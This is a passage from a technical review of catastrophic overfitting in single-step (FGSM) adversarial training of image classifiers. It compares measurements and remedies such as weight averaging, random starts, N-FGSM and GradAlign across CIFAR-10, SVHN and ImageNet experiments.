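The lemma explains why FGSM begins as a good attack, but it cannot explain the collapse, because training makes the weights dependent on one another. The ResNet-18's alignment rose from about 0.85 before training to 0.95 just before the collapse, so FGSM training at first made the loss more linear.

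### Between batches

An epoch on CIFAR-10 has almost 400 batches at the usual batch size of 128, so measuring once per epoch can hide the order of events. Teymourian and colleagues measured one FGSM run batch by batch. Gradient alignment and PertAlign, their measure that needs less computation, both began to fall near batch 3,775. FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated only around batch 3,825, so the loss surface began to bend about 50 batches before robustness fell. They describe an intermediate stage in which the decision boundary starts to wrap around the original image and its FGSM version, but the network does not yet misclassify the region between them.

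Pan studied the same event using the protocol he and Yao had designed for their benchmark. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, and saved checkpoints every 100 batches. In three runs with different seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In a run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the whole drop in robustness took 75 batches.

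Pan also looked for earlier signs at intervals of 50 batches. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy fell only afterwards. Teymourian and colleagues found the same order of events but a much shorter warning. The gradual decline is also hard to reconcile with Pan's coarser record, where the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint. The finer curves are smoothed, which spreads a sudden fall over more batches, so the true warning may be shorter.

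In the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the cosine's variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280 in two closely tracked runs, and each value became more strongly correlated with the one before. Physicists and ecologists see similar changes in systems that are close to a tipping point. Statistics recorded once per epoch were much less useful, giving a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses.

These measurements show that the gradients deteriorate before robustness disappears, as the argument from the training objective predicts, but they do not show why the gradients deteriorate. Measuring a run can also change it, because the extra tests use random numbers that training would otherwise have used. Pan found that adding the tests changed which seeds collapsed.

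### Which images and layers change first

Images lose their protection at different times. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at every checkpoint, using the same PGD starting points, and recorded when each image became persistently vulnerable. About 16% of the initially robust images did so at least 100 batches before the median image.

The images that failed early already had smaller margins in the healthy network, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The collapse therefore starts with images that were already close to being misclassified, and the average over all images makes it look more sudden than it is.

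It is less clear where in the network the collapse starts. Between Pan's checkpoints, the weights changed most in the later part of the network, where eight groups of convolutional weights accounted for 58% of the squared change. But restoring the most changed fifth of the weight groups to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier layers distort sooner and more severely. The two results need not conflict, because a ResNet-18 has most of its weights in its later layers, and a small change in an early layer can alter the input to every layer after it.

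### Averaged weights

At each checkpoint, Pan saved a second version of the network whose weights were a running average of the current ones. After every batch, the average $\bar w$ moves slightly towards the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w .$$

The average has an effective memory of about 2,000 batches, or five epochs. The averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse, with a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine between 0.75 and 0.83. To measure this, Pan had to recompute the stored means and variances the network uses to normalise its internal signals, because without that step the averaged network classified images no better than chance.

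Pan argues that the averaged weights are robust because random drift cancels out. In an informal proposition, he claims that the squared displacement of the current weights grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while that of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. These claims cannot both be true of the same random walk. If each step has variance $\sigma^2$, the position after $T$ steps has variance $\sigma^2 T$, and the average of all positions so far has variance of about $\sigma^2 T/3$, which is smaller but still grows with $T$.

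A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind the current weights. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the averaged network also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the current one. The same happened in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could examine. In the other seven CIFAR-10 runs, the average never collapsed. An average with a memory of five epochs should have collapsed too, unless the current weights recovered or kept moving around a robust region. Lag and cancellation may both contribute.

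### A flat path between two networks

To compare the robust and collapsed networks, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after, and recomputed the FGSM images at every value of $\alpha$. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed networks, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77%, and most of the drop began at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6 to 0.8. The loss at the collapsed end was no lower than at the start.

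Pan concludes that the objective does almost nothing to push the weights back. If $v$ is the direction of the drift and $\eta$ the learning rate, the expected movement along $v$ in one update is

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla_w \mathcal{L},\, v\rangle ,$$

which is close to zero if the objective $\mathcal{L}$ is flat in that direction. The random choice of training images can then move the weights along $v$ with little resistance.

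The interpolation supports this conclusion less directly than it seems. Because Pan recomputed the attack along the path, his objective includes the jumps when the attack changes direction. The gradient used in training excludes those jumps because each update treats the current FGSM images as constants. Suppose an update lowers the loss on the current images by 1%, and FGSM then produces new images on which the loss is 1% higher. The recomputed objective stays flat, even though each update pushes the weights in a definite direction. Measuring that push would require holding the FGSM images fixed and calculating the gradient along the drift.

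### Resetting the weights

Because the averaged weights were robust, Pan used them to repair the model. After each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes no more than five.

The threshold of 8 lies between the largest dip in 600 healthy epochs (6.5 points) and the smallest dip at the start of a collapse (9.6 points). In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset in the first abnormal epoch, and the network ended with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without the accuracy test, gave 49.99%. The recovery therefore came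 from the average, and the test only determined when to reset.

In his main experiments, Pan combined the reset with a different single-step method, partly to keep the average robust. This method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. None of four collapsed when resets were available, but only one of these needed a reset, and Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

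The test can also miss a collapse. In one run without resets, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59.2%, while accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%. The cosine between the attack directions also stayed high, so tracking it would not have revealed the collapse either.

Pan also tried the reset on plain FGSM training, where it helped little. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the 37.28% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where the averaged weights already limit the damage. When Pan removed the limits on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself deteriorating. Gently pulling the weights towards the average after every few batches left no robustness. Pan attributes these failures to a persistent bias in how the weights drift during plain FGSM training, which eventually shifts the average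 too.

### Whether the collapsed network has a lower training loss

Pan writes that the network "did not find a better minimum", but the 2020 results suggest that it did. The ResNet-18's FGSM accuracy doubled, and the four-filter network's FGSM loss fell. Pan's networks also became more accurate under FGSM during the collapse, so the disagreement is about how a network can become more accurate under its training attack without reducing its training loss.

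The choice of data is an unlikely explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used test images, while Pan's objective averages over the training attack's images. But networks usually do at least as well on training images as on test images, so given an FGSM accuracy of 86.7% on the test set, we would expect a similar or higher accuracy on the training set.

The starting point matters somewhat more. Pan's abstract describes a move from the weights just before the collapse to those just after it, but his interpolation starts from the averaged weights. Averaging often lowers the loss by itself, so the current weights just before the collapse could have had a loss several per cent above that of the average. If the loss then fell by that amount, the collapsed network would have the same loss as the starting point. Starting from the average could therefore hide a modest fall but not a large one,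 since the objective varied by no more than 7.5% on the earlier paths too.

Label smoothing could conceal more. The usual training target gives the correct class a probability of 100%. With ten classes and the benchmark's smoothing factor of 0.4, label smoothing lowers this to 64% and gives each of the other classes 4%. The table compares the losses under the two targets for a network that gives the correct class a given probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes.

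| Probability of the correct class | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| 64% | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.46 |

If the probability rises from 30% to 90%, the ordinary loss falls by more than 90%, but the smoothed loss does not change. A network could therefore become much better at resisting FGSM without any visible change in Pan's objective. Even if the network does not become overconfident, its smoothed loss can only fall from 2.30 to 1.44, so a 7.5% change is a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears.

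Label smoothing probably cannot keep the loss flat for long. It penalises overconfidence, so further training should bring the probabilities back towards 64%, and the loss would then fall below its level before the collapse. Pan's last checkpoint pairs come only a few hundred batches after the collapse, which may be too early to see this. He notes that the training attack no longer works by then, so the network is in practice training on clean images, which are easier to fit.

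The persistent bias in plain FGSM training is also evidence against a purely random drift. Pan measured the flat paths on networks trained this way, but his explanation for them relies on noise with no preferred direction. If the weights keep moving the same way, something in the updates must be pushing them that way, even if only slightly.

FGSM training with ordinary labels seems to end at a lower FGSM loss, but Pan's results make it doubtful that a large fall in loss sets off the collapse. One could test this directly by training without label smoothing, saving the current weights before and after the collapse, and comparing their FGSM loss on the same training images.

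### When small weight changes redirect the attack

Another group of explanations looks at how strongly the attack's direction depends on the weights. Let $M$ be the matrix of mixed derivatives $\partial^2 L/\partial x\,\partial\theta$, also called the mixed Hessian. After a small weight change $\Delta$, the gradient that FGSM uses becomes approximately

$$\nabla_x L(\theta+\Delta,\,x,\,y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x L(\theta,\,x,\,y) + M\Delta .$$

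If $M$ is large, a small update can greatly alter the attack.

Golgooni and colleagues connect this to pixels whose gradient is close to zero. FGSM uses only signs, so a tiny change in such a gradient can move the pixel from one end of its range to the other. They differentiated the FGSM loss with respect to the weights, including the effect of the weights on the altered image $x'$:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta,x',y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y) \;+\; \Big(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y) .$$

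The second term contains the derivative of the sign function, which is infinite at zero. They argue that the two terms must cancel at a minimum of the loss. If a pixel's gradient is zero at the original image, non-zero at the altered image and sensitive to the weights, the second term is infinite, so the first term, the ordinary training update, would have to be enormous to balance it.

This derivation does not describe the training algorithm. Gradient descent computes only the first term, so nothing forces it to balance that term against the second. The usual condition for a minimum also fails wherever a sign flips, because the FGSM loss can jump there.

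A weaker version of the argument still holds. The sign of a pixel's gradient flips when the corresponding entry of $M\Delta$ has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. More signs flip after an update when $M$ is larger and more gradients are near zero. If many flip, the network faces a substantially different attack from the one it has just learned to resist. Golgooni and colleagues add that robust networks have many near-zero input gradients, which would explain why the collapse comes late in training.

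Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The weights of three convolutional layers changed far more in the epoch of the collapse than in other epochs, and the FGSM perturbations for a fixed batch also changed abruptly. When they set the smallest 35% of the gradient entries to zero, neither the perturbations nor robustness changed suddenly. However, because they measured only once per epoch, the large weight change could have followed the collapse instead of causing it. Zeroing 35% of the entries also reduces the gradient step's Euclidean length by about a fifth, which by itself makes the linear approximation more accurate.

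*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) identifies rapid growth of the mixed Hessian as the cause of the collapse. It proposes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty prevented the collapse and made single-step training at least as robust as multi-step training. It also improved multi-step training, which suggests that a more stable attack direction is useful in general. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about what goes wrong specifically in single-step training.

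The mixed derivative could also explain Pan's flat paths. Moving the weights along a direction $v$ may hardly change the loss but, if $Mv$ is large, still turn the attack away from the harmful perturbations. Pan measured the loss and robustness along the drift, but not $Mv$, so this connection is still a conjecture.

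## Changing the attack used in training

Records of training runs show the order of events but don't establish the cause, so researchers have also changed the training attack to see whether the collapse goes away. One test is whether reducing a network's influence over its training attack reduces gradient masking, as the argument of Tramèr and colleagues implies.

### Perturbations from fixed networks

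Tramèr and colleagues tested the prediction with a method they called ensemble adversarial training. They trained a new network alongside two or three ImageNet networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way and whose parameters stayed fixed. In each batch, Step-LL images replaced half of the clean ones. The gradients for these images came from either the new network or one of the fixed ones, chosen at random. The new network could still weaken perturbations computed from its own gradients, but not those computed from the fixed networks' gradients.

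The table gives error rates in percent with a budget of 16/256. The transfer column shows the highest error among 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean | Step-LL | Worst transfer | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 19% |
| Inception v3 | own perturbations only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 7% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 13% |
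| Inception v3 | ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 17% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | own perturbations only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 14% |

Ensemble training reversed most of the drop in the approximation ratio that single-step training had caused, as expected from the argument. However, the ensemble networks trained less often on their own Step-LL perturbations, which alone would raise their Step-LL loss and therefore the ratio. A comparison of two other attacks is less open to this doubt. On the masked Inception v3, R+Step-LL, which starts with a random step, had done more damage than the two-step iterative attack, which starts with a step along the gradient. After ensemble training, the iterative attack did more damage, as is normal.

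The ensemble networks were still not robust to white-box attacks. R+Step-LL and the iterative least-likely attack caused about as many errors on them as on the network trained only on its own perturbations, which had misclassified 64.8% of R+Step-LL images. More informative gradients are not enough to make a network robust, since ordinary networks have them too. The transferred perturbations also approximated the inner maximisation poorly. In the earlier transfer test, the most effective transferred perturbations caused 43.8% error on the ordinary Inception v3, while perturbations computed on that network itself caused 69.6%.

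Adding a third fixed network reduced the share of batches that used the new network's own gradients from 1/3 to 1/4. White-box Step-LL error rose by 13.3 points, while the worst transfer error fell by only 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied perturbations added little. The ensemble networks also trained for longer (280 epochs for Inception v3, against 187 for the earlier network) and in smaller batches, so the source of the perturbations was not the only difference.

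They also proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, provided these are not much stronger on average than the attacks used in training. One of the ensemble networks came first among 70 defences in the opening round of the 2017 competition. But the newer transferred attacks caused at least 78% error on all these networks, so they evidently did not meet the bound's condition.

### Two kinds of random start

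Adding a random start to the single-step attack is a smaller change, because the attack still uses only the gradients of the network being trained. This attack, R+FGSM, had exposed gradient masking in tests, but training on it did not prevent masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained their MNIST network A on R+FGSM images for 100 epochs. It classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly but only 18.0% of images from 20-step PGD.

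Wong and colleagues suspected the details of the random step. To test the uniform start and the longer gradient step of their own version separately, they trained MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds per setting:

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 up or down | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| 0.15 up or down | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| uniform in the box | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
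| uniform in the box | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The standard deviations in the first two rows are about as large as the means, so some runs must have ended far more robust than others. The 18.0% from a single run is therefore weak evidence about R+FGSM training in general. The uniform start made the larger difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the same change, a uniform start, raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. Lengthening the gradient step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it further, to 46.06%. Training with seven PGD steps reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Wong and colleagues also tried starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which is unrelated to the current images. They got 42.37%, so the form of the start seemed to matter little.

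Step size mattered much more. Robustness rose with step size up to 10/255, but the networks collapsed above 11/255. At 16/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0.00%.

### Exact verification on handwritten digits

PGD uses gradients, so the 46.06% accuracy against it could in principle reflect masking that PGD does not overcome. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which represents a ReLU network exactly by using a variable for whether each unit is on or off. A solver can then find an adversarial example or prove that none exists.

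They trained one network on PGD images and one on FGSM images with a uniform start, both with a budget of 0.3.

| Training | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM with uniform start | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD overestimated the robustness of the FGSM-trained network by about 0.7 percentage points, slightly less than for the PGD-trained one. This is the strongest evidence that single-step training can produce a robust model, because it does not depend on the strength of any attack. However, it covers only a third of the training budget. The solver could not finish in reasonable time at the full 0.3 or on larger networks, so a gap between PGD and the true maximum could still exist there.

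### Diversity or length

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel to the edge of its range, and R+FGSM moves it either to the edge or back to its original value. A network could then learn to resist only perturbations of these sizes. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations fell between the original value and the edge more often for a collapsed network than for a robust one.

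Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing the variety from the perturbations used in PGD training, a method that works. They computed PGD-10 perturbations as usual, then moved every pixel to the edge of its range, so the network trained only on corners of the box, as in FGSM training. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training and 0.00% after FGSM training, with five seeds each. Training on corners alone can therefore make a network robust if the attack finds harmful ones.

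They proposed that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Suppose a pixel starts at a uniformly random value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then moves up by $\alpha$. It ends uniformly between $\alpha-\varepsilon$ and $\alpha+\varepsilon$, and clipping pulls every value above $\varepsilon$ back to the edge. This happens to a share $\alpha/(2\varepsilon)$ of pixels. The mean squared change is therefore

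$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big(\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} u^2\,du + \alpha\varepsilon^2\Big) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}.$$

A downward step gives the same result. Multiplying by the number of pixel values $d$ and taking the square root gives the upper bound on the expected Euclidean length in their Lemma 1. For the recommended step $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the three terms add up to

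$$(0.333 + 0.781 - 0.326)\,\varepsilon^2 = 0.789\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The square root is $0.888\,\varepsilon$, or about 7.1/255 per pixel for a budget of 8/255, whereas FGSM always moves the full 8/255. The error bound for the linear approximation is proportional to the squared length, so it is 21% lower than for FGSM. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the formula gives $\varepsilon^2$, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. For the same budget, this is a step of 16/255, the size at which the networks of Wong and colleagues collapsed.

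The proof assumes that a pixel's starting value is uniformly distributed regardless of the sign of its gradient. This is exactly true only if the two are independent. With 3,072 pixel values, one pixel's starting value should rarely determine the sign of its own gradient, so the error is probably small.

If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work just as well without randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 from the original image and reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, against 45.60% with the random start. But both figures come from runs with early stopping, which can hide a later collapse.

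In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. Accuracy ended at 0.11% with a step of 6/255 and 0.03% with a step of 7/255. Steps of 5/255 or less avoided this collapse, but the best accuracy among them was only 36.38%. A slightly shorter step may therefore only postpone the collapse, and a much shorter one trains the network against a smaller range of perturbations than it will face.

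### What else the noise does

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then varied the length, diversity and direction of the perturbations separately. In one test, they computed perturbations with a random start and then stretched them to the full length of an FGSM perturbation. With a budget of 8/255, training did not collapse when the gradient step was at most three quarters of the budget, but it did when the step was the whole budget. With a budget of 12/255, training avoided collapse only when the step was at most half the budget. At each budget, all the stretched perturbations had the same length, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

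The remaining perturbations pointed more in the random direction and less along the gradient, which made them safer but less useful. At a budget of 8/255, the best checkpoint trained with a gradient step of a quarter of the budget reached 34.05% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.8% for a step of three quarters.

Another of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments is harder to reconcile with either explanation. Random-start FGSM adds noise to the input, computes the gradient at that noisy point, and takes its step from the same point. They gradually replaced the noise used to compute the gradient with independent noise, while the step still started from the original noisy point. Training collapsed earlier as they replaced more of the noise.

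The diversity of the perturbations, which they measured as one minus the cosine between two perturbations of the same image, hardly changed before the collapse. The expected squared length was also the same, because the calculation behind Lemma 1 still applies. But the attack now used a gradient computed at one point to take a step from another, which weakens the attack only once gradients within the box begin to differ.

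They also drew starting points only from the corners of the box, which removed most of the variety. With a step of 1.5 times the budget, every pixel changed by either the full budget or half of it. The best checkpoint reached 42.72% accuracy under PGD, practically the same as the 42.69% with uniform starts, so training perturbations evidently do not have to cover the whole box.

### Longer perturbations without a collapse

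Training without clipping provided more direct evidence against the length explanation. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) proposed adding uniform noise to each image and then taking a full FGSM step from the noisy image, even if the result leaves the box. The method is meant only for training, since such a large change could alter what a person sees in the image.

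De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, developed the idea into N-FGSM, which also lets the noise exceed the budget:

$$x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-k,k]^d, \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big).$$

Their usual setting is $k = 2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, so a single pixel can change by up to three times the budget. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the mean squared change per pixel is $k^2/3 + \alpha^2 = 2.33\,\varepsilon^2$. For a budget of 8/255, the root-mean-square change is 12.2/255 per pixel, about 50% more than with FGSM.

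The table compares this with other settings on CIFAR-10. The first four rows come from Wong and colleagues and the rest from de Jorge and colleagues. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and their accuracies are measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. The other columns are in units of 1/255. The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change, calculated from the formulas above.

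| Noise limit | Gradient step | Clipped to the box | Typical change per pixel | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | yes | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 6.5 | 44.01% |
| 8 | 10 | yes | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| 8 | 16 | yes | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| 8 | 10 | no | 11.0 | 49.68% |
| 8 | 12 | no | 12.9 | 0.00% |
| 16 | 8 | no | 12.2 | 48.12% |
| 24 | 12 | no | 18.3 | 50.23% |

The longest perturbations in the table gave the most robust network, so a long perturbation does not by itself cause a collapse. The ratio of the gradient step to the noise limit better separates the rows where training collapsed, all with ratios of 1.5 or more, from those where it did not, all with ratios of 1.25 or less. This cannot be a general rule, because plain FGSM has no noise and still works at small budgets, while random starts with a ratio of 1.25 fail at larger budgets.

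De Jorge and colleagues found that both changes were necessary. FGSM without noise collapsed even with longer steps, and training with noise alone gave the network little robustness. Clipping the perturbations back to the box removed part of the gradient step, and with strong noise it removed so much that the perturbations resembled pure noise. Longer training perturbations do not help every method. When the team trained random-start FGSM with a budget of 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, accuracy under PGD dropped from 46.08% to 0.0%.

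They suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth. A short calculation makes this plausible. For noise that is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, the average loss around an image is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\eta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{k^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Training on noisy images therefore penalises positive curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the noise limit. Noise of 16/255 is not small in this sense, but the measurements point the same way. After training, the loss surface was about as smooth with N-FGSM as with an explicit penalty on non-linearity. The length of the gradients stayed low as well, whereas it rose by several orders of magnitude in networks that collapsed.

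### Penalising misaligned gradients

If FGSM training fails because the loss stops being linear in the box, forcing it to stay linear should prevent the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d.$$

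The expectation is one minus the gradient alignment, so the penalty is zero when the gradients agree perfectly. Training still uses ordinary FGSM with the full step from the original image, so this is the cleanest test of the mechanism. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating the input gradients with respect to the parameters. Because of this second round of backpropagation, training takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

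The penalty prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, including 24/255 and 32/255, which are too large to be practical. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.02% to 47.58% at 8/255, and from 0.00% to 28.88% at 16/255. The result also depended on the penalty's strength, as one would expect if the penalty was preventing the collapse. At 16/255, a weak penalty prevented it in some runs but not in others. De Jorge and colleagues found that the strength recommended for 8/255 failed in a longer training run, but about three times that strength succeeded.

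A gradient penalty can have side effects, such as shortening the gradients, that might explain the result instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore combined FGSM training with two older penalties. One shrinks the gradient, and the other shrinks the difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM point, as in the curvature experiment of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

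| Penalty | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Gradient length | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| Difference between two gradients | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

All three penalties worked at the smaller budget. At the larger one, shrinking the gradients was unreliable, while GradAlign, which depends only on their directions, worked best. This supports the view that FGSM training fails when the gradient's direction changes within the box.

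Even without a collapse, FGSM training produces less robust models than training with a longer attack. Training on PGD-10 images reached 50.04% and 33.24% at the two budgets. The gap was wider on SVHN at 12/255, where GradAlign reached 24.04% and PGD-10 reached 38.32%. A classifier that always gives the most common answer would score 18.50% there. N-FGSM matches GradAlign at 8/255 (48.12% against 48.14% in tests by de Jorge and colleagues) without the extra computation. It sometimes needs adjustment too, such as stronger noise on SVHN at 12/255.

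### Larger budgets and a second step

Single-step training is safer at small budgets, as the bound on FGSM's error suggests. A random start raises the largest safe budget but does not remove the limit. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, the model trained with a random start had 0% accuracy under PGD. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for longer, with a gradient step equal to the budget, and found limits of 5/255 for plain FGSM, 8/255 with a random start, and 11/255 with a random start and no clipping.

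The same dependence appears when other norms limit the perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues trained with limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length and on the sum of absolute pixel changes. FGSM training collapsed in both cases, but only at limits much larger than researchers usually test, which may explain why most reports of the collapse concern the maximum norm. N-FGSM again prevented the collapse.

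On ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues also saw no collapse at 2/255 and 4/255, but their results at 6/255 reverse those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Accuracy under PGD was 0.08% after plain FGSM training, compared with 20.6% in the earlier runs, and 16.49% after random-start training, compared with 0.1%. Both methods seem to be near their limit at 6/255, so small differences in training could determine which one collapses.

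Taking a second gradient step also raises the perturbation size at which training collapses, but does not prevent collapse at larger sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with two PGD steps, each half the perturbation budget, starting at the original image. At 8/255, this reached 48.43% robust accuracy, slightly better than GradAlign. At 16/255, robust accuracy averaged 9.92% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 14.00, so at least some runs must have collapsed. Adding GradAlign to the two-step attack raised the average to 29.80% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.42.

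The size of each step may explain this limit. With a budget of 16/255, each of the two steps is 8/255, and plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 fails at that size. With a budget of 8/255, each step is 4/255, a size at which plain FGSM training works. The SVHN results also fit this explanation. Plain FGSM training works there up to about 4/255, and two-step training was stable with a budget of 8/255 but erratic with 12/255. Multi-step training may therefore be reliable partly because its steps are short, so the loss only has to be nearly linear over a small distance at a time.

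### Attacks whose length depends on the network

FGSM takes a step of fixed length, so a network can weaken it only by making the step point in the wrong direction or overshoot. DeepFool instead uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, then moves slightly farther than that. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step version of DeepFool and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. Robustness to PGD began to fall at epoch 36 and was gone by about epoch 65, while accuracy against the training attack rose.

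Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM-trained networks had a new decision boundary close to the image along the gradient, so a step of about 20% of the usual length did the most damage. The network that collapsed after DeepFool training had no such boundary, and longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones. The DeepFool attack failed because its perturbations had shrunk.

A steeper gradient can cause this shrinkage. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival, and $g$ is the gradient of that difference, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is

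$$\frac{m}{\|g\|_1}$$

per pixel. Making the scores steeper near the image lowers this estimate even if the true boundary is no closer. The gradients of the loss did lengthen suddenly in the DeepFool run, though the boundary also moved closer to the images, so steepness may account for only part of the change.

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed adapting the step length to each image. Because short steps fool a collapsed network better than long ones, they searched along the FGSM direction for the shortest step that makes the network misclassify the image, and trained on that. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, the method reached 33.01% accuracy under PGD, well below the 46.08% of random-start FGSM, although its clean accuracy was higher (89.02% against 84.05%). At larger budgets it could not prevent the collapse, even with twice as many points along the search. The attack may be too weak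 to train against because it stops at the first error.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack's step as the loss becomes more curved, so increasing the curvature does less to weaken the attack.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, multiplying each random-start FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. This prevented the collapse at every budget they tested and gave more robust networks than the search did. The random factor also makes perturbations shorter on average, which may account for some of the benefit. But as in ensemble training, part of the attack does not depend on the network being trained. N-FGSM and GradAlign prevent the collapse even though their gradient direction still depends on that network, so this dependence seems to lead to collapse only when the loss can also become curved.

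## Changing the data and the network

GradAlign and N-FGSM prevent the collapse by keeping the loss nearly linear around each image, but this doesn't explain why FGSM training makes the loss curved. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the reason in the images. If they could cause a collapse by changing only the data, the change would point to the usual cause.

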